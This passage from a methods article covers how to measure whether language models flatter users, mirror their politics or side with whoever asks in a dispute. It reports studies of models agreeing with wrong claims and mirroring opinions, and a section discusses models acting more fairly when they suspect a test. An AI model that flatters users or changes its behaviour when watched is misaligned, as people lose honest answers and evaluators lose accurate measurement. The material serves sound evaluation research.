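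The wording of the prompt may also have enlarged the shifts. It tells the model it is writing "for a user whose background is provided below" and forbids it to mention that background. A model could reasonably take this as a request to tailor its answer to the user. In a 30-item check, Qwen3-32B still shifted when the description appeared in the user's message instead of the system prompt, so the location of the text does not explain the effect, but such a request might.

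The opinions raise a different problem, because each one comes with an argument. A reply that moves to the right after a forceful case for the right may reflect persuasion rather than sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that models accept many claims just because the claims are in the prompt, whoever makes them. A researcher could measure how much of the shift depends on the user by presenting the same argument as a letter from a newspaper reader, then subtracting the resulting shift from the one that occurs when the user makes the argument.

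None of the 13 models is a current flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these shifts may be larger or smaller in the assistants most people use at the end of 2026.

### Controls for the presence of a profile

Adding a profile of the user makes a prompt longer and more personal, and either change could alter the answer. Comparing prompts with and without a profile cannot separate these effects from the effect of the profile's content.

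*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., October 2026) includes a control for this. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from an assistant, each for an invented person. They sent the messages to 14 models with no profile, with a one-paragraph profile of that person, or with a profile of somebody else. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

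The matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus at the low end and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini at the high end. Somebody else's profile made little difference. A long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so extra text does not explain the increase.

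The people in this study are not defined by their politics. A mismatched profile is also not a perfectly neutral control. If a message that fits a nurse is paired with a retired farmer's profile, the contradiction may make the model's response more cautious, which could hide an effect of having any profile. A profile that fits any message, such as one with only a first name and a hobby, would avoid this.

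A political test can remove most of the problem by comparing two profiles. Suppose that any profile moves a model's answers 1 point to the right, and that the model also moves 3 points towards the user. A conservative profile then shifts the answers by +4 and a progressive one by −2. Half the difference is 3, the movement towards the user, and the effect of having a profile cancels out. The gaps in Fu and colleagues' table reduce the problem in this way because they compare right-leaning users with left-leaning ones, but the average shifts for both signals together do not.

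### How Anthropic and OpenAI test even-handedness

AI companies publish political tests of their own models that look similar but have a different purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for each side of an issue. A Claude model judges whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused to help.

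In that first round, in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, still used the same 1,350 pairs. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt and refused 2.1% of requests, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for Mythos 5.

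According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic reported in October an even-handedness score of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, also ran 36 pairs of its own on Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A judge from another developer found the replies even-handed in 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, but even 36 out of 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

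OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses sets of five prompts instead of pairs. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. A model scores the replies from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

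One of OpenAI's five measures, user escalation, comes close to measuring sycophancy. It penalises a reply that repeats and amplifies the political slant of the question. The other four penalise dismissing the user's view, giving the model's own political opinions, presenting one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. The overall score combines all five, so it can fall without any change in how much the model mirrors its users.

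An even-handed model can still be sycophantic. Suppose an assistant tells every progressive that a tax rise is clearly right and every conservative that it is clearly wrong, arguing both positions with equal depth and evidence. It could get full marks for even-handedness on such a pair, and would lose marks only on the separate measure of whether it acknowledges opposing views. An assistant that favours the tax rise whoever asks would do badly on even-handedness because it would argue one side better than the other, but it wouldn't be sycophantic.

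The prompts also differ in more than the user's identity. In OpenAI's examples on immigration, the mildly liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants who cross the southern border, and the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers to these questions would differ even if the same person asked both. To measure sycophancy, a researcher would keep the question the same and change only a line about the user.

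### Separating a fixed opinion from mirroring

Researchers can measure both a model's own opinion and its sycophancy in one test by varying the user's position on a fixed topic. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) used a language model to play a user who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or was undecided. It held five-turn conversations with an assistant in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, such as abortion and gun rights. The assistant had an opinion of its own if it took the same side with all three users, and was mirroring if its side changed with the user's.

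Across 13 assistants, the median mirroring rate was 50% when the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the user argued without asking for it. Many assistants that seemed to have firm opinions in the first kind of conversation mirrored the user in the second. As with the arguments Fu and colleagues used, some of this mirroring may be persuasion, since the user who agreed and the user who disagreed presented different evidence.

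### Two neighbours from different parties

These experiments all concern public questions. In a private quarrel, a user's politics usually doesn't indicate which answer they want. Suppose Robin and Sam are now neighbours who disagree about Sam's barking dog, and Robin volunteers for the Democrats and Sam for the Republicans. An assistant could still favour whichever neighbour is the user, or favour one party's supporters regardless of who is asking.

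A party swap can separate the two if the text of the dispute mentions both neighbours' volunteering. Let the user's advantage be the percentage of runs in which the assistant sides with the user, minus 50. Call it *A*ᴅ when the Democrat is the user and *A*ʀ when the Republican is. In an evenly balanced dispute:

sycophancy = (*A*ᴅ + *A*ʀ) / 2

lean towards Democrats = (*A*ᴅ − *A*ʀ) / 2

If the assistant sides with the Democratic user in 64% of runs and the Republican user in 56%, their advantages over an even split are 14 and 6 points. Sycophancy is the average of the two, 10 points, and the lean towards Democrats is half the difference, 4 points. Being the user therefore raises either neighbour's chances by 10 points. The user-favouring gap is 20 points, because the assistant sides with Robin in 64% of runs when Robin is the user and 44% when Sam is.

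A researcher who tested only the Democratic user would see a 14-point advantage and could not tell how much of it was sycophancy. Testing only the Republican user would give 6 points and make the assistant look much less sycophantic than it is.

Real disputes are rarely balanced. If Robin has the better case, Robin will win more often for that reason, and the formula will count this as a lean towards Democrats. The solution is to swap the neighbours' politics as well. In this example, the assistant has the same sycophancy of 10 points and the same lean of 4, and Robin's better case is worth 6:

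| Robin | Sam | User | Assistant sides with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Republican | Robin | 70% |
| Democrat | Republican | Sam | 50% |
| Republican | Democrat | Robin | 62% |
| Republican | Democrat | Sam | 58% |

The top two rows give the correct sycophancy, 10 points, but a lean of 10 points towards Democrats. The bottom two rows give the same sycophancy but a lean of 2 points towards Republicans. Averaging the two leans, +10 and −2, gives the true lean of +4 because Robin's better case helps the Democrat in one pair and the Republican in the other. A party swap alone is therefore enough to estimate sycophancy, but estimating partisan lean also requires an attribute swap. A researcher with many disputes could instead assign the parties at random and rely on the strengths of the cases to average out.

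The formula also assumes that the assistant favours Democratic and Republican users equally. If it doesn't, half of the difference is counted as partisan lean. A blinded version can help separate the two, as in the crossed gender design. Suppose that when no user is identified, the assistant sides with the Democrat in 51% of runs, averaged over both assignments of politics. Its lean is then only 1 point, and the other 3 points come from favouring Democratic users more. A Democrat would have to gain 13 points from being the user, and a Republican 7, to produce the same results. The average is still 10, so the estimate of sycophancy does not change.

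These sums work well when the percentages are near 50. In one-sided disputes, a researcher should use log-odds instead.

The dispute should be about something nonpolitical, such as a dog, because a quarrel over a campaign sign or a gun would bring back the policy opinions that this design is meant to exclude. Even then, mentioning party politics is odd enough that an assistant might recognise the test. A control version, in which one neighbour volunteers at a library and the other at an animal shelter, would show how much the verdicts change when the prompt contains an equally irrelevant detail that isn't political.

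## Other explanations for a difference within a pair

Having one neighbour volunteer at the animal shelter instead of the library is a placebo swap, a change that should not matter. If it changes the verdict on the barking dog, the reason is probably neither politics nor sycophancy. Besides the order of the answers, the elimination of suspects and one-sided evidence, which earlier sections covered, a difference within a pair can come from the wording of the story, what an assistant infers about the parties, grammar, reasonable adaptation to the user, or an assistant's suspicion that it is being tested.

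### Verdicts that change with the wording

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the 2,939 forum posts in 11 ways, then gave every version to four models. Changing a trivial detail, such as the weather, changed 6.9% of verdicts. Removing a sentence changed 7.9%, and adding an irrelevant one changed 8.1%. Retelling the story in the third person, with the poster as "the main person", changed 27.3%.

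| Model | Posts on which three identical runs disagreed | Verdicts changed by trivial edits | Verdicts changed by first- or third-person rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

The move to the third person may account for only about six points of the 27.3%. Another rewrite kept the story in the first person and only removed the forum's style, so that the post ended with "Am I at fault?", and it changed 21.3% of verdicts. The move to the third person also did not clearly help or hurt the narrator, so the 27.3% does not show that models favour a narrator who says "I". Verdicts that put all the blame on one person became less common, whether that person was the narrator or not, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one became more common.

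The instructions to the models may have changed too. The paper describes them in one place as tailored to each format and in another as identical. When the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, 22.5% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed, so both prompts in a pair need the same instructions in the same place.

A raw flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a placebo swap changes the verdict. Repeating the same prompt is a weaker check because it measures only random variation between runs. The paper concludes that trivial edits cause no more flips than this variation, since they changed 7.5% of verdicts on average and three identical runs disagreed on 8.3% of posts. But when three runs are not unanimous, two of them usually still match, so a single new run would differ from the majority in fewer than 8.3% of posts, probably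 3% to 6%. Trivial edits therefore seem to change some verdicts that a repeat would not.

The placebo should resemble the real swap and change about as much text:

| Real swap | Possible placebo |
|---|---|
| "I am Robin" becomes "I am Sam" | "I am Robin" becomes "My name is Robin" |
| Sam retells Robin's story | Robin tells the same story again in new words |
| A man's name becomes a woman's | A man's name becomes another man's |
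| A Democratic volunteer becomes a Republican one | A library volunteer becomes an animal shelter volunteer |

Suppose retelling a dispute from the other side flips 25% of verdicts, and rewording it from the same side flips 21%. Most of the 25% then probably comes from the change in wording. The same-side rewording is a placebo, so it should also produce about as many changes in Robin's favour as in Sam's. If it doesn't, something in the set-up favours one of them.

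### Why both accounts should be rewritten

In ELEPHANT's main set of pairs, a person wrote one account and GPT-4o wrote the other, so a difference in style may help explain why some models cleared the other party more often. If one model writes both accounts from the same list of facts, its style affects both narrators. Sharma and colleagues took a similar precaution by having GPT-4o write all four gender versions of each post.

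A rewrite can keep the facts but change the tone, which affects verdicts in ways that are hard to predict. In the fragility study, two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that every one preserved the central conflict. But when one type of rewrite had the narrator add a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator rose by 1.9 points, although a sycophantic model should agree with the narrator. If GPT-4o made the other party sound more defensive than the original poster, the retelling could get a less favorable verdict for that reason alone.

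A round trip would help detect such effects. A model retells Robin's story from Sam's side, then retells the result from Robin's side. If the verdicts on the original and final versions differ, favouritism towards the user cannot be the reason, because Robin narrates both. The rewriting must have changed the tone or lost some facts.

### What an assistant infers from a party's gender

Even a one-word change can alter more than the researcher intended. Suppose Robin tells an assistant that Sam said "You'll regret this" during an argument about the pans. The assistant may infer that Robin is in physical danger if Sam is a man, but that Sam is threatening to complain to the landlord if Sam is a woman. It could then blame the man more because it inferred a worse threat.

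Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the general condition. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if they lead the reader to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. If *B* stands for these background beliefs, the condition is:

*B*(man) = *B*(woman)

Assigning the versions at random does not stop readers from inferring other differences between them, because readers make those inferences after reading. Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and described it either as a democracy or not. They then asked what respondents believed about ten background features of the country. In the simplest version of the scenario, the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly Christian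 U.S. ally, so any difference in their support for an attack could have come from those beliefs.

A researcher can ask an assistant, in separate conversations, how likely Sam is to hurt Robin and whether Sam has probably done this before. Dafoe and colleagues call such questions placebo tests, because the answers should not differ between versions of the prompt. If the answers depend on Sam's gender, the two prompts are not information equivalent. The test is imperfect, because the assistant may state a belief when asked that played no part in its verdict.

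Of the three remedies that Dafoe and colleagues compared, asking people to think of the scenario in the abstract made no difference, and adding details helped mainly with the features those details described. In another of their experiments, participants read about a welfare applicant called either Emily or Latoya. Adding a rating of her work made the two groups' beliefs about her experience more alike, but the groups still differed on whether she had grown up poor.

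The most effective remedy was to make the attribute depend on chance within the story. In one version, a president either survived a shooting and the country remained a democracy, or died and the army took over. Readers had little reason to infer anything else about the country from the outcome.

A story can't plausibly have chance determine someone's gender during a quarrel, so a gender swap has to rely on added details. The researcher could write that Sam threatened to tell the landlord about the pans and has never hurt anyone. If the gender gap then disappears, the danger the model inferred probably explains it.

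For a party swap, it works better to let chance decide who writes. An assistant might otherwise infer something from the fact that Robin asked, for example that Robin has more doubts than Sam. The prompt could state that the flatmates tossed a coin to decide who would write and that only the writer will see the reply. The user's identity would then give the assistant no evidence about either flatmate.

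### Whether gender or race can change on its own

The added details raise a harder problem. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that nobody can change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. On her view, race is a system of social meanings built up over centuries, not a trait added to an otherwise neutral person, and it affects what everything else about the person means.

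Her example is a school diploma. A researcher who wants a Black and a white applicant to be equally educated might give both a diploma. But segregation and neglect have left large average differences between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may read the same diploma differently for each applicant. Giving the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school invites other assumptions, and a racially integrated school may be unusual in that city, so any choice requires judging which comparison is fair.

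Kohler-Hausmann thinks audit studies reveal discrimination because people already believe that applicants with those résumés deserve the same response. That is a moral belief, which the experiment cannot establish. Similarly, in the case of Sam's threat, whether an assistant may treat a man's threat as more dangerous than a woman's depends on which inferences from gender are fair, not just on whether the verdict changed.

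Several replies try to keep the experiment while accepting that race is socially constructed. The statisticians Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 that an audit changes the employer's perception of race, not race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about them, such as what they earn. A researcher who holds those beliefs fixed may be removing part of the effect, and needs a moral reason for doing so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend such assumptions, but they do not object to testing for discrimination.

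Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list the same painting as either and see how the bids change. Similarly, a name on a résumé signals race, and a researcher can change the name without changing anyone's race.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, treat race as a higher-level description of many smaller features. They compare it to redness in the example of a bird that pecks at anything red. Every red object is a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet, so changing its colour to blue also changes its shade, but its redness can still cause the pecking. A researcher has to list the features that make up a race or a gender, and critics can then dispute the list.

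Neither Weinberger nor Mossé and colleagues claim to remove the moral judgment, so they disagree less than it first appears. A gender swap can show that changing Sam's pronouns changed the verdict. To call the change unfair, the researcher also has to say which inferences from gender an impartial judge may make.

The objection is much weaker against a party swap, because being the user is a role either flatmate can take without becoming a different kind of person. The assistant might still infer something from who is asking, but using a coin toss to decide who asks can address that.

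### The word "I", the addressee and the user

When a narrator writes "I left the pans to soak", the narrator is the subject of the sentence, the sender of the message and the person who will get the reply. Any of these could affect the verdict.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested first-person and third-person wording on multiple-choice questions with seven small models. Before each question came a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong answer. The models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. First-person statements drew 13.6% more agreement on average than third-person ones, such as statements of what a professor believes. But this comparison changes both the pronoun and the person who holds the opinion, so it cannot show which of the two matters.

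Four versions of a dispute would separate them. In this invented example, the facts stay the same and the figures are the percentage of runs in which an assistant sides with Robin:

| Who sends the message | How the story refers to Robin | Sides with Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | "I" | 70% |
| Robin | "Robin" | 66% |
| A stranger | "I", in a letter from Robin | 56% |
| A stranger | "Robin" | 52% |

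The word "I" adds 4 points and being the user adds 14. A researcher who compared only the top and bottom rows would find an 18-point difference and could not tell how much came from each. Adding "I am Robin" or "I am Sam" to a third-person story avoids the problem.

In *No Matter Who You Are* (October 2026), Sun, Jun and colleagues study the role of the person addressed. They call the quality of being directed at somebody "addressivity". They suspected that chat models are sycophantic because these models, unlike base models, have learned to answer a person.

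The researchers searched Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B for internal features that respond to three signs of an addressee, namely chat formatting, an instruction to reply instead of continuing a text, and the use of "I" instead of "my friend". They then strengthened or weakened these features and measured sycophancy. It changed significantly in the expected direction in 112 of 120 comparisons in the two chat models, but in only 4 of 64 in the base models. The instruction to reply had the strongest effect. In Llama's chat model, the formatting and the pronoun shared a feature, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

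Sun and colleagues also trained two Gemma models on messages labeled "John" instead of "user". When they replaced John with five other names, the models were about as sycophantic as before. The larger model abandoned a correct answer when challenged 55% of the time for John and 54% for the other names. They conclude that the presence of an addressee matters, not the addressee's identity.

The result suggests only that the favouritism depends on being in the user's position rather than on a particular name, and it comes from small models released in 2024. It does not mean that a model would treat Robin and Sam alike, because each name took the user's place in a separate conversation and no test had two parties competing for the model's support.

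A researcher could test the idea on disputes by making the user and the addressee different people. For example, a landlord could ask the assistant to judge a dispute between Robin and Sam, with the verdict written as a letter to Robin in one conversation and to Sam in another. If the verdict changes to favour whoever receives the letter, the assistant favours the person it is writing to, since the landlord is the user both times. Shapira and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a small effect, because on their factual questions it made little difference whether the user or only a grader would see the answer.

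### Personalisation and sycophancy

A real effect of the user's identity may still not be sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the common ways of measuring sycophancy. They warned that tests that describe the user, for example as a doctoral student at MIT, may confuse sycophancy with personalisation, since a model can give that student a more technical answer without flattering them. They also found that none of the methods they reviewed measured how people perceive the answers, although the word "sycophancy" describes an attempt to win approval. They recommend a more neutral term, such as "response alignment", when such evidence is missing.

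*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. In three studies, 877 people read conversations with a chatbot and rated its behaviour. The resulting scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Chatbots told to be agreeable and flattering scored higher on all three. People also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, which is another reason to score warmth separately from the verdict.

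A calm, critical-sounding reply can still take Robin's side, so these ratings cannot replace a matched pair. But a matched pair cannot show whether Robin would feel flattered, which the ratings can help measure.

Adapting to the user is legitimate when the right answer depends on who is asking. If someone asks which party's programme best fits their own values, the answer needs to take those values into account. An assistant can also reasonably adjust its tone, level of detail and practical advice. It might suggest how Robin could politely raise the subject of the pans and how Sam could answer the complaint. But whether it was unreasonable to leave the pans overnight does not depend on which flatmate asks.

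Personal facts can be relevant to the verdict too. If Sam has a painful hand condition and can't scrub pans in the evening, a fair judge should take that into account equally whether Sam or Robin is the user. The researcher should therefore put the fact in the text of the dispute, which appears in both prompts, rather than in a profile that appears only when Sam is the user.

Scoring the verdict and the advice separately distinguishes personalisation from side-taking. The replies to Robin and Sam can recommend different next steps, but they should not contradict each other about who did what, how serious it was or who was more at fault.

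### Recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave more fairly than it would with an ordinary user. Pairing the prompts cancels this effect only if it changes support for the same party by the same amount in both. Suppose an assistant normally sides with Robin in 60% of runs when Robin is the user and in 40% when Sam is:

| Effect of recognising the test | Robin is the user | Sam is the user | Gap in points |
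|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 5 points against Robin in both versions | 55% | 35% | 20 |
| 8 points against the user in both versions | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 8 points against the user, but only when Robin is the user | 52% | 40% | 12 |

An effect that always counts against Robin cancels out, but an effort not to favour the user changes the gap even if it is equally strong in both versions, because it lowers support for Robin when Robin is the user and raises it when the other person is. The measured gap would be 4 points for an assistant that gives real users an advantage of 20. If the assistant recognises only one version as a test, the gap is also wrong, though by less in this example.

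A researcher can look for this by asking the model in a separate conversation what each prompt is for, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and comparing the answers for the two versions. However, the question may create the suspicion, and a model can react to a test without mentioning it. A more direct method is to run the disputes both as bare test questions and inside long, untidy messages like those real people write. If the gap is larger in the realistic messages, recognition is one possible reason. Adding "this is a test of fairness" to both versions would show how much announcing the test changes the gap.

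A model may have seen a forum post and its verdict during training, but it cannot have seen a retelling that a researcher has just written. It could then repeat the forum's verdict for the original poster but judge the other party's version afresh. The fragility study used posts from early 2025 partly to reduce overlap with training data, but newer models may well have trained on them. Using recent disputes and rewriting both accounts makes it less likely that a model will recognise either one.

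## How many disputes and repetitions a test needs

A well-designed test can still miss favouritism if it has too few disputes. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that a real effect of the expected size would give a significant result in 80% of tests. The number of disputes needed depends mainly on how often verdicts flip and how strongly the flips lean one way.

### Why pairing saves data

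A matched pair removes differences between disputes from the comparison, just as sending both applications to one employer removes differences between employers. If *A* and *B* are the verdicts on the two versions, the variance of their difference is:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance would be zero if a researcher used a separate set of disputes for each version. With matched pairs, it is positive as long as a dispute tends to get the same verdict in both versions. Pairing reduces the amount of data needed, and the reduction is larger when the verdicts are more consistent.

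For McNemar's test, which compares the flips in each direction, Connor's 1987 formula gives the number of pairs *n* from the flip rate *f* and the net shift *s*:

*n* = [1.96 √*f* + 0.842 √(*f* − *s*²)]² / *s*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.842 to 80% power. Two models from the gender study by Sharma and colleagues show how much the answer can vary:

| Model | Flip rate | Net shift | Pairs needed | Prompts needed in each arm without pairing |
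|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 4.8 points | 362 | about 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 1.7 points | 1,709 | about 2,100 |

A paired test of GPT-5 mini needs 362 pairs, or 724 prompts, while an unpaired test would need about 2,000 prompts. Pairing helps much less with DeepSeek because it blames the narrator in only 4% of posts. Two unrelated posts would get different verdicts from DeepSeek 7.7% of the time, which is not much more than its flip rate of 6.3%. GPT-5 mini blames the narrator in 18% of posts, so two unrelated posts would get different verdicts from it 29.5% of the time.

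The net shift affects the required number of pairs most, because the formula divides by its square. If the flip rate stays the same, detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

### Lessons from audits of employers

Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2018), in *To Match or Not to Match?*, a handbook chapter on audit studies, warn that researchers often assume without checking that pairing helps. They calculate the sample needed to detect a difference of five percentage points with 90% power. If 85% of employers treat both applicants alike, 603 pairs are enough, but if only 75% do, 1,035 are needed. (Their formula gives slightly lower numbers than Connor's.) If fewer than half of employers treat both applicants alike, an unpaired design needs fewer applications than a paired one.

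An assistant would have to flip on more than half of its disputes to reach that point. But DeepSeek's results show that pairing can also save little when flips are rare, if nearly all the verdicts are the same.

Their own audit shows how easily a test can be too small. Two applicants, one of whom reported a misdemeanour arrest, applied to each of 300 employers. Thirty-nine employers called back only the applicant without the arrest and 27 called back only the one with the arrest, a net difference of 4 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is 2.2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If these are the true rates, a test would need about 1,077 employers to have 80% power.

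Vuolo and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to estimate how often the two applicants get different responses, then doing the calculations for a range of plausible values. A pilot is much easier with an assistant than with employers, because it takes only a few hundred requests and doesn't alert anyone to the test.

A test that is too small can also exaggerate an effect. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, notes that a significant estimate from an underpowered study is probably too large. Suppose a researcher tests GPT-5 mini on only 100 pairs and gets 11 flips, about as many as expected. An exact test would be significant only if at least 10 of the 11 went the same way, which would happen about 15% of the time. The net shift would then be at least 9 points, nearly twice the true shift of 4.8.

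### Counting disputes instead of calls

Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about how an assistant treats its users. If the details of one dispute happen to trigger an assistant's biases, they will do so on every run. The unit of analysis is therefore the dispute, and a thousand runs on one dispute cannot show how the assistant handles others.

The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs:

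design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of repeats, and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Each repeat counts as an independent answer if *r* is 0, while all the repeats together count as one if *r* is 1. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur treated their 50 repeats of each prompt as independent. But they set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in how a model picks its words, so most repeats should have given the same answer. If *r* was 0.9, the design effect was 1 + 49 × 0.9, or 45.1, and the 50 repeats gave about as much information as 1.1 independent answers.

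The 20,000 verdicts from each model would then give about as much information as 440 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on the user's share of wins would grow from 0.7 percentage points to 4.7. GPT-4o's tilt of 3.0 points towards the user would no longer be significant, and Mistral Large's tilt of 4.7 points against the user would be borderline.

This is only an illustration, because the paper does not report *r*. Some answers varied, because most of the published percentages are not whole numbers, as they would be if a model always repeated its answers to the 100 questions. The true margin may also be smaller than 4.7 points, because a model that treats the wrong answer to a question as correct will wrongly award the bet to the user in some versions and to the friend in others, and these mistakes partly cancel. Ben Natan and Tsur could settle the matter by calculating the user's average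 advantage for each question and testing the 100 averages.

The correlation varies widely between tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models that edit code, ran 36 tasks 13 times each. Its design effects range from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so the 13 repeats were equivalent to anywhere from 5.4 independent runs to just over one.

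Researchers don't need to estimate *r* if they resample the disputes. They repeatedly draw a new sample from the original set, with replacement, keeping all the answers to each dispute together. They then measure how much the result varies between samples. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this automatically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for different wordings of one question, which are not independent either. It cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small, which means that correct margins of error would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

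### Random changes and real flips

Some flips come only from random variation between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured this variation by collecting five verdicts on every gender version of 150 posts. On average, 90% to 93% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched the majority verdict for the same prompt, depending on the version.

This agreement is lower than it sounds. If five verdicts split four to one, 80% match the majority, but 4 of the 10 possible pairs of verdicts differ. If they split three to two, 60% match and 6 of the 10 pairs differ. The chance that two runs differ is therefore between 1.5 and 2 times the share of verdicts outside the majority. The same calculation for all four models gives:

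| Model | Verdicts matching the majority | Chance that two identical prompts get different verdicts | Pairs that flipped when a gender changed | Flips favouring women | Flips favouring men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90–93% | 10.5–20% | 10.7% | 3,502 | 1,326 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94–96% | 6–12% | 6.3% | 1,820 | 1,039 |
| Qwen-32B | 92–94% | 9–16% | 19.1% | 5,474 | 3,116 |
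| Llama-3.1-70B | 98–99% | 1.5–4% | 5.2% | 1,714 | 631 |

Random variation alone could account for the number of flips in GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek, so GPT-5 mini's 10.7% flip rate is not evidence that it responds to gender. The direction of its flips is evidence, because 73% of them favoured women, and random changes should favour men and women equally often.

The counts pool four comparisons for each of the 11,270 posts, so the pairs are not all independent. But the design effect for four comparisons cannot exceed 4, and even at 4, GPT-5 mini's imbalance would be far larger than chance could explain.

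Random flips cancel out in the net shift on average, but they increase its margin of error, so a test needs more pairs. If GPT-5 mini had the same net shift of 4.8 points but a flip rate of only 6%, about 200 pairs would be enough instead of 362.

### More disputes or more repeats

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeats reduces only prediction noise. For a test of side-taking with *n* disputes and *m* repeats of each version, the standard error of the average gap is:

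standard error = √[(*D*² + *P*²/*m*) / *n*]

*D* is the standard deviation of the true gap between disputes, and *P* is the standard deviation that random variation adds when each version runs once. Suppose *D* is 20 percentage points and *P* is 40:

| Disputes | Repeats of each version | Total calls | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 800 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 16 | 3,200 | 2.2 |
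| 400 | 1 | 800 | 2.2 |

Running each version of 400 disputes once is as precise as running each version of 100 disputes 16 times, and it takes a quarter of the calls. With only 100 disputes, no number of repeats could bring the standard error below 2 points. New disputes are therefore a better use of a fixed number of calls than repeats, but someone has to write and check them.

Repeats can still be worthwhile. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeats reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models, not different users of one model, so a pilot would be needed to check whether the same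 holds for disputes.

The evidence for a claim about one dispute comes entirely from repeated runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of which brands language models recommend, calculates that five repeats of a prompt give only about 15% to 23% power to detect even a large difference, and that 80% power takes 15 to 25 repeats. A researcher reporting that an assistant changed sides in the quarrel over the washing-up should therefore run each version at least that many times.

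### What sixty disputes can detect

Christian and Mazor treated each of their 60 disputes as one observation. With 60 observations, the smallest effect a test can detect with 80% power is (1.96 + 0.84) / √60, or about 0.36 standard deviations. The effects they found were far larger, at 3.42 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.18 for GPT-4.1.

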